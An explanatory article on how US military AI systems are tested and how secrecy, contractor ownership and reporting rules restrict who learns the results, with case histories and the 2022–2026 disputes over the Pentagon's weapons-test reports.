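# Secrecy about military AI test results: effects on safety learning and accountability

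## What military AI tests measure and how the results are restricted

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone and satellite images, translate speech, steer uncrewed vehicles and suggest targets. Before they field such a system, and again while it is in service, they run it under set conditions to judge whether it works and is safe to use, a process called test and evaluation. In the United States, the contractors and programme offices that develop a system test it first. Separate test agencies in the military services then test it, and for major weapons these agencies answer to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of those who buy them.

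Much of what testers find stays inside the government, and some of it stays inside a single programme. An enemy could use a test report to find a weapon's weak points, but the same report may be the only warning for another unit about to depend on the same software, or for a legislator about to fund more of it. The dispute over secrecy is about who should read such reports, in how much detail and how soon.

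### One classifier, from the developer to the field

An image classifier is a program that labels images, for example by marking the drone images that contain military vehicles. Developers train it by showing it many labelled pictures and correcting its wrong answers, rather than by writing rules for what a truck looks like. They continue until its internal settings, which can number in the hundreds of millions, produce the right label most of the time. Most of the difficulty in testing military AI comes from this method, called machine learning.

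Developmental testing checks the classifier against its technical specification. The developers run it on labelled images that they kept out of training and count four outcomes: vehicles found, vehicles missed, false alarms, and empty scenes correctly passed over. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images contain a vehicle, and the classifier finds 80 of them but also flags 120 empty scenes. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 40 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.6 per cent, but a program that always answered "no vehicle" would score 99 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a terrorism predictor that never predicts an attack and is almost always right.

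A useful developer's report also breaks these rates down by conditions such as season, light, camera angle and tree cover, because a good overall rate can hide a very bad one under trees. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, and the report compares these scores with actual accuracy. About nine in ten of the images labelled as vehicles with 90 per cent confidence should contain one. If only six in ten do, an analyst who relies on the score will approve too many false alarms.

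In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system under conditions close to combat. The test measures whether they can accomplish a mission with it, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. The detailed rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep a set of images that shares nothing with the training data and that the developer never sees. It should contain unfamiliar scenes and allow for faulty inputs. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. For the vehicle classifier, this yields a count of operator errors, such as false alarms that an analyst accepted or real vehicles that the analyst dismissed after repeated false alarms.

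The manual also requires tests against deception and attack. Evasion means altering an input to fool the system, perhaps with a painted panel or a plywood decoy. Data poisoning means tampering with the pictures it learned from. The result might be a list of the disguises that worked, which is among the most sensitive things a test can reveal. The manual's procedures centre on systems that learn from labelled examples. The Pentagon has left out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, until test methods mature.

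A model that does well in its developer's tests may not do well in military ones. In a report on testing, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance. It therefore recommended that testers keep revising their metrics (CNAS, 2025).

Once the classifier is in service, testers compare incoming images with those used in training, track the error rate where someone can verify the correct answer, and set thresholds at which the unit must retrain the model or go back to an older version. This monitoring depends on equipment, because a failure that isn't recorded can't appear in any test results, secret or public. As the National Academies pointed out, an aircraft has to record its sensor data in a usable form and send them back to the people who retrain the model, and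 forward units often lack the bandwidth.

### Why a result travels badly

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers can fire an artillery piece at a few ranges and temperatures and estimate what happens in between, because its performance mostly changes smoothly. They can use physics to predict where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. With machine learning, the guidebook explains, a tiny change in the input can sharply change the output, and failures can be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of concentrated at the edges, with no theory to predict where they are.

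Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case, so testers have to search for the worst case separately, using each result to choose the next test. A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a vehicle classifier may have learned to recognise muddy tracks because the vehicles in its training pictures always stood in mud. If the test pictures have the same bias, it will pass the test and then fail on a paved road. To predict behaviour beyond the tested conditions, evaluators need to know why the model gave its answers as well as how many were right.

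Test results also become outdated. Every retraining on new data changes a model's performance, and the size and direction of the change are generally unpredictable. Performance can also fall when the software stays the same, for example because the enemy repaints its trucks or the unit moves from desert to forest. Engineers call this drift. Both Pentagon documents provide for re-evaluation after updates and drift, and the guidebook advises programmes to keep test data from all of development.

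A test result for a learning system is specific to one version of the model, one body of data and one set of conditions. Another unit learns little from the verdict alone, "effective" or "not effective". It also needs to know which version was tested, over what terrain and against which disguises, but security officers are most likely to withhold those details.

### Five ways a result stays out of sight

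The best-known restriction is classification, which applies to information whose release an authorised official has judged would damage national security. The White House's executive order *EO 13526* (2010) allows officials to classify, among other things, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of military systems, but not to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) notes that the executive branch makes most classification decisions. The department that ran a test therefore usually also decides whether the result is secret.

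People with lawful access to a classified report can challenge its classification internally. Outsiders can request a review under Executive Order 13526 and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. But they must describe the document specifically enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort, which is hard if they do not know the test took place. If a review does not release a report sooner, the order declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, with exceptions. Under that rule, a report written in 2026 would be declassified on 31 December 2051, long after the software it describes has gone out of use.

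Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a marking less restrictive than classification. It covers information that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government policy says must be safeguarded or kept from general release. Agencies apply the marking, and readers need an official purpose but no security clearance. The legal grounds are scattered across many laws. In 2006, Secrecy News drew attention to a catalogue of statutes that restrict unclassified material on security grounds, in *Protection of Unclassified Security-Related Information*. A holder who thinks a marking is wrong can raise it with the agency that applied it. An outsider can file a freedom-of-information request, which an agency cannot lawfully refuse because of the marking alone.

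Contractor ownership can hide a result even from the government's own testers. The contract settles which training data, models and performance records the company must hand over, and companies may regard these as valuable property. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that government testers sometimes cannot query a model separately from the rest of the system or inspect its internals, and must judge the finished system from its behaviour. The 2024 manual makes programme managers responsible for securing the data and the rights to use them. Officials can dispute a company's restrictive marking on material it has delivered, but they have little claim to material that the contract never required. They therefore need to negotiate access before signing the contract, and the guidebook suggests asking for bids at several levels of data sharing so that they can compare the prices.

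When someone requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency decides whether an exemption applies. The exemption for classified records, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* reproduces, requires that an executive order authorise the secrecy and that the record be "in fact properly classified". Other exemptions protect trade secrets, internal deliberations and material that a separate statute shields. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. A judge may read the record in private, though courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

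A test report can go unpublished without anyone deciding to withhold it. The report goes to the programme office and stays on file because nobody has a duty to release it. The AI manual has only one sentence on reporting, which refers testers to other rules, chiefly the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Outsiders can still request the report, but they must first know it exists.

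Who can still read the result depends on which of these restrictions applies, and several can apply to the same report.

| Restriction | Programme staff and other services | Congress and auditors | Allies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Those with a clearance and a need to know | Members by virtue of office; staff and auditors with clearance and need | Only after a decision to disclose | No, until declassification |
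| CUI | Those with an official purpose | Generally yes | If the marking and the agency allow it | Only after review for release |
| Contractor ownership | As far as the contract allows | What the government holds; more by subpoena or audit | As the contract or company permits | Only what the company or the law releases |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | Unaffected | Committees and auditors unaffected | No special access | No, unless an appeal or lawsuit succeeds |
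| Non-publication | Those who know to ask | Those who know to ask | On request | On request, subject to exemptions |

In practice, people who qualify to see test results often do not learn of them. A congressional committee may be entitled to see a classified test of the vehicle classifier but never learn that the test took place. Another service may have cleared engineers who need the results, but the programme office does not recognise that need because it does not know they use the same model.

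### Method, data, failure and fix

The parts of a military AI test carry different risks when they become public. The Pentagon cleared both its guidebook and its AI manual for public release, so anyone, including a foreign army, can read how American testers are supposed to work. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), an international group of experts, including Chinese and American members, called on states to publish aspects of their test processes, which is much less than publishing results. A particular test plan is more sensitive than a general method because its scenarios show which fights an army expects.

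Raw data are usually riskier to release. The images from a classifier test can show how sharp the drone's camera is and where it has flown, and an adversary could use them to train a copy of the classifier and practise against it. The independent test images also need to be kept from the developer, because if the classifier is trained on them, the test no longer shows how well it performs on new images.

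How much a reported failure helps an enemy depends on the level of detail. Knowing that a classifier misses many vehicles in snow is of some use, but knowing the exact pattern of white paint that defeats it is far more useful. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that even public invitations to bid on AI systems can reveal gaps in what the military can do. It recommends putting general requirements in public documents and sensitive ones in closed or classified documents. The same division could work for test reports.

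A known weakness is most useful to an enemy from its discovery until the last unit installs the repair, so announcing a repair too early exposes the units still waiting for it. The danger falls after that, but with machine learning it may not fall to zero, because retraining on snowy images, for example, can leave part of the weakness in place or create a new one. Neither side knows whether this has happened until somebody retests the new version.

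### Safety learning and accountability

People who object to secret test results may be concerned about safety learning or about accountability. Safety learning involves noticing a failure, explaining it, telling those exposed to it, fixing it and checking the fix. Accountability exists when someone outside the programme can learn what happened, demand reasons and impose consequences.

Militaries and developers can learn quite well from test results shared only through restricted channels. If testers find that the vehicle classifier mistakes snow-covered buses for army trucks, a classified notice can reach every unit that uses it, the developer can retrain it, and the testers can check the new version on fresh images. But the notice must reach everyone exposed to the fault, including any ally that bought the software or any service that uses it under another name, and give enough detail for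 them to act on.

Accountability requires sharing test results with different readers, often in less detail. A legislator deciding whether to buy more of the classifier doesn't need to know about the paint pattern, but she does need to know that the system failed its test, that the programme office knew, and whether anyone fielded it anyway. A brief public verdict may tell her this without giving an engineer in another service anything to work with. Accountability also requires the power to act on the results. An inspector general may read the complete file and question everyone involved, but still only be able to recommend a remedy.

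## Arguments for and against restricting test results

The dispute is over which test results to restrict, for how long, and whether sharing them through restricted channels can serve the same purposes as publishing them. Few people want armed forces to publish every result, or none. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, concluded in 1997 that the United States kept too much secret, but accepted that military plans and key technologies need protection. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, written partly for the officials who classify nuclear research, devotes a chapter to the harm that classification does.

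### Pooling rare failures

When several programmes use the same component, each may run too few trials to catch a rare fault. Their combined trials could reveal it, but secrecy can stop them from comparing results.

Suppose five programmes use the same image-recognition component, which fails in 2 per cent of trials in fog, and each runs 50 such trials. Each programme has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of seeing no failure, so on average nearly two of the five will see none. If they pool their 250 trials, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Pooling also makes a pattern easier to recognise. One failure is easy to dismiss as a fluke, but the chance of seeing two or more rises from 26 per cent for a single programme to 96 per cent for the pooled trials.

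A component that has never failed in testing could still have a substantial failure rate, especially if it has had few trials. Statisticians estimate how high that rate could be with a 95 per cent upper bound, which is the failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n. After 50 trials without a failure, the bound is about 6 per cent, so the component could still be failing about once in 17 attempts. After 250, it is about 1.2 per cent, or once in 83 attempts.

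These figures hold only if all five programmes use the same version of the component, "fog" means much the same in each test, and the trials are independent. Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to get wrong. If a programme flies ten trials on each of five foggy mornings, and all the trials on one morning succeed or fail together, it has in effect five independent trials, not 50. Its chance of seeing no failure rises to 90 per cent, and even the pooled programmes have a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault.

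Programmes also have to share their successes, because a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of failures without the number of trials. Public collections of AI failures do not fill this gap. According to the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sharing reports of accidents and near misses is common in aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, but the open AI incident databases of the time consisted mainly of journalists' investigations.

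The best reply is that programmes can pool results without publishing them. If five cleared programme offices exchange their results, they have the same 250 trials, and the same chance of finding the fault, as if they had published them. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to share results across programmes, but not a reason for or against releasing them to the public.

Cleared offices may not exchange their results in practice, and the Pentagon's own leadership has doubts about the classification system they would have to use. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, issued a memorandum blaming outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction", as Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Feinberg wrote that the procedures produce incorrect classifications, make it harder for systems to work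 together and trap vital data in "stovepipes", vertical channels within one organisation that don't connect to others. He also wrote that they erode public trust by delaying the release of important information. An Air Force notice in August had described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages.

Feinberg was writing about classification in general and arguing for a new AI system that would help decide what is secret. Still, his complaint undercuts the assumption that information moves freely once everyone involved has a clearance. Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, told Lawrence that an AI classification system could make mistakes faster and expose sensitive material through allies with weak cybersecurity. He also raised the aggregation argument, that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The same argument figures in the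 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's weapons-test reports.

### Telling the people at risk

People can guard against a fault only if they know about it. Under need-to-know rules, someone else decides whether to tell them, and that person may not understand the danger. So people can keep working near a hazard that others in the same organisation could have explained to them.

*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how this happened in the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Scientists at Los Alamos designed the bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge separated the uranium for it. The Army kept the two apart, and most of the Oak Ridge staff did not know what the uranium was for. When the Oak Ridge staff kept getting a measurement wrong, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and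 learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

The Army had dismissed the danger because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a small fraction of that amount, dissolved in water, could start a lethal reaction. Feynman inspected the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported, with stacks of boxes on both sides of the same wall. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman refused, arguing that they could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them. A colonel then let him explain the physics, and the Oak Ridge engineers set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

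This is Feynman's own story, told partly for laughs, but it explains well how a need-to-know rule can fail. Some people understood the hazard and others knew how the plant worked, but nobody knew both, so nobody could see that they needed to share the information. Segrè discovered the problem by accident, on a visit about something else.

A defender of restriction can point out that the remedy was also secret, since the colonel explained the physics to only a few dozen more people and Germany learned nothing. On this view, a classified warning to every unit that uses a military AI system would also be enough. Such a warning can reach people whom the government can identify and clear, but not a bus driver whose vehicle a classifier mistakes for an army truck, or allied soldiers whose government does not know that the software is in use near them.

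### Mistakes that insiders share

People with the same training, information and career interests are likely to make the same mistakes. Outsiders are better placed to notice them, but they can't criticise work they aren't allowed to read, so secrecy lets shared mistakes last longer. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made this argument about national security officials in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Without accusing them of bad faith, she wrote that they have the same biases as everyone else and that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink.

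In science, peer review is meant to catch such mistakes. Quist thought that errors from inadequate review might be among the most expensive results of classifying research. A secret report has few readers, and perhaps none is expert enough to find the flaw. Even colleagues with the right clearance may not be allowed to discuss the work if they have no official need to know about it. According to the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, a Pentagon advisory panel led by the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded in 1970 that classifying technical information may "easily do far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion. These are mostly the opinions of experienced scientists and officials, who did not compare the number of errors in secret and open work.

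The best reply is that a government can give its critics security clearances. In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers to overseas bases around the Soviet Union in a crisis, and it crowded the facilities at each base together to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, realised that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounted in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the command resisted, partly because it feared embarrassment before Congress. It changed its plans only after the analysts went around it and briefed senior Air Force leaders.

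*What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes a 1981 exercise in which a "red team" playing the enemy tested the B-2 stealth bomber's design against new Soviet-style air defences. The exercise showed that the aircraft would need to fly low as well as high, and the engineers changed its shape. This happened inside one of the most secret programmes in the country. Secret criticism can therefore work, provided that the critics are independent and can reach someone with the power to overrule the programme. The RAND analysts, by contrast, nearly failed because they lacked such a person.

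### Hiding embarrassment

Officials can lose money, promotions or their jobs when a test goes badly, and their own department usually decides who may read the result. Since outsiders can't see classified results, they can't tell whether one was classified because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. Some officials will therefore use secrecy to protect themselves.

The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (the Moynihan Commission) describes secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. Officials gain power by controlling information, and the commission found that some of them welcome the insulation from scrutiny. Its main proposal was a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy, and to leave information unclassified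 in cases of significant doubt. Twenty years later, a witness told Congress, in testimony that Unredacted published, that most of the commission's recommendations had never been implemented.

For his 1993 book *Limits of Safety*, Sagan searched national security archives for accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found evidence of concealment. He argues that senior officers have good reason to blame an accident on a junior operator, because this clears them of responsibility and costs less than changing the system. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can.

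During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated safety rules by rigging their nuclear missiles so that they could launch them on their own. During an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. That same October, a radar operator loaded a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and the air defence command received a report that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. As Sagan wrote, the military did not change the relevant procedures after these incidents, and American commands repeated many of the same risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

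The Malmstrom case is weaker evidence against classification than it appears, because the officers deceived their own superiors, who had every clearance they needed. Publishing the investigators' report would not have helped, because the report was already wrong. Sagan expects states that build nuclear weapons covertly to monitor safety poorly, because compartmentalisation keeps overseers out and no public debate challenges military interests. This is a more direct link to secrecy, but it is mainly a prediction from his theory of organisations.

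Defenders can also reply that American rules already forbid classifying information to conceal an error, and that insiders sometimes expose the truth. In 1980 a repairman in Arkansas dropped part of a wrench, which pierced a Titan II missile. The missile eventually exploded, throwing its nuclear warhead 200 yards from the silo. The Air Force blamed a mechanic who had died. Yet this and other accidents led to safer missile fuel, less sensitive explosives and better devices to prevent accidental detonation, as Sagan acknowledged in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, persuaded the Pentagon to make these changes over the objections of senior Air Force officers. The engineers already knew the secrets, but they still needed years of persistence, and a public explosion had already made the danger hard to deny.

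### Giving an enemy time to act

The most familiar argument for restriction is that an enemy can exploit a known weakness until every unit has the fix, so a government should withhold the details at least until then.

The history of stealth aircraft shows that rivals read each other's published work. The Soviet engineer Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how the edges of an object scatter radar waves, and Soviet journals printed his theory. According to Collier, engineers at the American company Northrop used English translations to design aircraft that radar could hardly detect, while the Soviet military showed no interest in applying the theory to planes. A test report listing the angles at which an aircraft shows up on radar would be useful to a rival much sooner than a general theory like Ufimtsev's.

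Critics can accept this argument and still reply that it justifies only a delay, and only for details that an enemy could use. The Moynihan Commission proposed treating every secret as having a life cycle, since some information needs protection for a day and some for a generation. Under its draft law, secrecy would lapse after ten years unless the agency certified a continuing risk. Ten years would still be very slow for software that changes every few months.

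The head start may also be shorter than officials expect. Quist described how research groups in three countries independently measured the number of neutrons released when uranium splits, within a few weeks of one another in 1939. He concluded that classifying basic research usually delays others without stopping them, though he stressed that delay can be very valuable with weapons of mass destruction. An enemy that faces a classifier in combat every day can likewise try one paint pattern after another and watch which trucks survive. If the enemy finds the weakness this way, secrecy no longer protects the classifier and mainly keeps other users uninformed.

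Restricting too much information can also endanger the secrets that matter. A Pentagon committee warned in 1956 that so many papers were classified that people had become casual about protecting them. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy agreed four decades later, when officials were still making an estimated 3.6 million classification decisions a year. On this view, a short list of exploitable weaknesses would be safer if the government did not also classify millions of documents that don't need to be secret.

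### Training against the test

Publishing test images can make a test useless, because developers can then train a model on them and raise its score without improving its performance in the field.

Test images that get into a classifier's training data can inflate its score. For example, a classifier that finds 80 per cent of vehicles in new images might be tested on 1,000 images that each contain a vehicle. If it has trained on 300 of those images and learned them perfectly, it will find all 300 of those vehicles and 560 of the other 700. Its score rises to 86 per cent, but it is no better at finding vehicles on a battlefield. The error is worse if a buyer uses the score to choose between this classifier and one that scored 83 per cent without training on any test images, because the buyer may pick the weaker classifier.

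The risk that developers will tune a model to the test is a much stronger reason for hiding the test images than for hiding the score. An agency can publish which version it tested, under what broad conditions and with what result, while keeping the images secret so it can use them again. It can also release old images once it has replaced them. The developer usually has the strongest motive to cheat and may well have a security clearance. Classification keeps the images from journalists and foreign armies, but keeping them from a cleared developer requires a separate rule on access. Even then, a developer who receives a score after every attempt can tune a model to the test without seeing the images.

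Hiding a test prevents outsiders from checking whether it is any good. They would miss a bias in the images, such as vehicles always standing in mud. Someone independent of both the developer and the testers needs to look at the images, though that person could do so under a security clearance.

### Speaking in confidence

Investigators and testers depend on people who admit mistakes. A pilot may have ignored a warning, or an engineer may have suspected a fault and signed the form anyway. People who expect punishment or publicity will say less, so promising confidentiality should get them to share information they would otherwise withhold. The Moynihan Commission accepted similar reasoning for debates among officials, who need to be able to disagree in private before they settle on a policy.

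Sagan's work on blame supports the claim that fear keeps people quiet, but he described fear of superiors, who receive secret reports directly. The officers at Malmstrom were not candid despite working under very tight secrecy. Witnesses need protection from punishment as well as from publicity. For this reason, some armed forces grant a safety privilege, a rule against releasing what people tell a safety investigation or using it to punish them.

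The argument that people speak less candidly when their words may be published covers only part of a test report. It applies to what an operator told an interviewer about accepting a false alarm, but not to the number of false alarms, which comes from a computer log and is no less accurate if published.

### Overseers in place of the public

Members of Congress, inspectors general and independent test officials can read secret reports on the public's behalf, and some of them control money or can compel answers. Supporters of restriction argue that if these officials do their job, citizens can hold a programme accountable without reading its test results.

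Collier cites the B-2 bomber as evidence that this can work. At first only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned the Pentagon that hiding the bomber's cost was eroding support for it. In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee demanded the most basic figures, and the defense secretary released some of them. Congress then passed a law that kept certain features of the bomber secret but required disclosure of other information. Its reporting rules for highly secret programmes remain in force.

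But the overseers did not act alone, since journalists had been investigating the secret budget, and one of them won a Pulitzer Prize for it in 1988. Congress also demanded partial publication, which suggests that its members did not think private briefings were enough. The main dispute was over cost, which is easier for legislators to understand than an AI system's error rates in different conditions.

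Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025) centers on this difficulty. The title refers to national security secrecy, which keeps most people from seeing what the government does, and to AI itself, because even its programmers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. An overseer with clearance can normally get past the secrecy by asking an official to justify a decision, but if the decision relied on an AI system, the official may not know the reasons either. Legislators may not find out what made a weapon fail, how much it did on its own, or whether an intelligence report relied on AI, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. In a March 2026 lecture, which Handrinos described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026), Deeks added that Congress depends on the executive for its information, while courts must wait for someone to bring a case. She would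 rely on a wider set of overseers, including allies and technology companies, though she considers none of them sufficient.

Reviewers accepted much of this diagnosis but doubted that the overseers could cope. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) asked whether Congress should receive the training data, the outputs, or just a list of systems. Existing reporting laws deal with separate events such as a covert operation, whereas a battlefield AI system may run continuously. She also thought companies were unlikely to restrain the government while urging it to adopt AI and warning against regulation. Her best counterexample to the assumption that only people with security clearances can be told is the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's important opinions for release, and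 the redacted versions have let the public judge whether some secret programmes were lawful.

*Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* (Virginia Law Weekly, September 2025) reports that Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned the book's concern about AI's opacity. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Overseers have long relied on instruments they could not build or explain. But his comparison depends on the system being accurate, and the evidence for that is in the test results. Testing can measure a model's errors without anyone seeing inside it. A committee that knew the error rates, the test conditions and the version tested could judge a system that nobody can fully explain, but it would have to get that information from the department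 that wants to use the system.

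## The Pentagon's weapons-test reports and their removal from public view

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed links on its website to 25 years of annual reports on how well American weapons had performed in tests. The reports are unclassified and cover aircraft, ships, rifles and software, including some systems that use AI. The Pentagon defended the removal with the aggregation argument, which holds that an adversary could use AI to combine individually harmless facts from the reports into a guide to American weaknesses. The same reasoning could justify withholding almost any test result, so it matters whether the argument is sound in this case.

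### An office that can only report

During the Vietnam War, American soldiers and Marines fought with M16 rifles that jammed. The military knew about the problem but did not fix it during testing because it was rushing to get the rifles to the troops, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, later failed its tests. After these scandals, the Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 for an independent test office, which Congress created that year. According to Defense News, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. In live-fire testing, testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it survives.

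The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* separates the office from the officials who buy weapons. The president appoints and may dismiss the director, a civilian who can go to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The armed services must promptly give the director the results of their operational tests and access to their records. When a test of a major weapon raises a safety concern, the director must ensure that the programme's manager learns of it in time to consider it in purchasing decisions. Each year the director sends a report on the tests to the Pentagon's leaders and Congress at the same time. The services may comment on a draft, but if their comments are late, the director can issue the report without them.

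CNN reported in 2025 that the office has no legal power to stop a programme when it finds a problem. Its influence depends on whether people who control money or purchases read its findings and act on them, so restricting who may read the reports can also limit that influence.

### Restrictions in 2001 and 2022

The Pentagon first took the reports off the web after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Anyone could still request a printed copy, a trade publisher sold electronic access, and two watchdog groups posted material from the report on their own websites, so the restriction inconvenienced readers without keeping the contents from a foreign government that wanted them. Christie wanted the reports back online because the law already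 let the office put sensitive findings in a classified version. By May 2026 they were back on the office's website, which listed every annual report since 2000.

During President Trump's first term, Democratic congressman Adam Smith warned that the Pentagon planned to give Congress the complete report only in classified form, according to Inside Defense. The office denied similar claims.

A more serious restriction came under President Biden. In December 2021 the office announced that it would issue two editions of its report, one for the public and one marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). Both appeared in January 2022, and the public edition lacked performance details for 22 programmes. Its entry on the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter gave no information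 about how the aircraft had performed in tests.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon's leaders that officials would use the marking to avoid disclosing failures and would be less likely to fix faults the public could not see. After news of her letter, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the office had hidden nothing from Congress, whose members could read the CUI edition. Warren was predicting how officials would behave, and neither side measured whether repairs slowed down. A statement by Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting head, supported her suspicion. He told Breaking Defense that the armed services would decide what to mark as controlled, which meant that an independent office was letting the services decide how much the public learned about their own weapons.

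Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the office went back to a single public report the next month. Its director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the two editions, saying they had let the office tell Congress and Pentagon staff more, but he acknowledged that one releasable report complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law. The new report included the kind of detail that readers had been missing. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*, soldiers with their current equipment consistently outperformed those wearing the Army's new augmented-reality goggles. Most of the soldiers who tried the goggles reported at least one symptom such as dizziness, nausea or eyestrain. The testers also criticised the F-35 fighter programme for sending "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software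 to operational units.

### The cuts of May 2025

The office has had opponents since its creation, who have often blamed it for delaying weapons and raising their cost. Congressional supporters of the weapons industry tried to abolish it in the fiscal 1996 defence bill. Responsible Statecraft noted that independent assessments found its testing did not cause undue delay or expense.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its civilian posts and end its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Officials who spoke to CNN disputed that the office was redundant, saying that nobody else independently audits equipment across all the armed services.

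The best evidence on what followed comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. From January to June 2026, GAO auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed officials in the test office and elsewhere in the Pentagon, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit organisation that supplied the contractors. They found that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. By January 2026 it had 45. The cyber unit had nine of its earlier ten posts, but the land warfare unit had only five of its earlier 19. The office also closed a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own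 oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, though published figures differ. GAO's figures come from the office's data for each fiscal year, while the others come from the office's published oversight lists, as in Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

| Measure | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Fall |
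|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 | 76%; 64% |
| Programmes overseen, by fiscal year (GAO) | 265 in 2024 | 173 in 2025 | 35% |
| Programmes on the published list (Defense-Aerospace) | 251 in 2024 | 152 in August 2025 | 39% |

The two programme counts probably differ because they date from different times, and perhaps because the office also oversees classified programmes that it may leave off a public list. Either way, more than a third of the programmes were removed from oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number of programmes before the removals, but GAO's table shows that 173 were left afterwards.

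Not all of these removals put troops at risk. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The XM7, the Army's new rifle, lost its oversight of operational testing, although the office was created partly because of problems with the M16, an earlier Army rifle.

The workload still grew. There were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the order, nearly six with 30 posts and about four with 45. This is a rough measure, since the posts include administrative staff and leave out military officers and contractors. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. They thought the cuts had made it more likely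 that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

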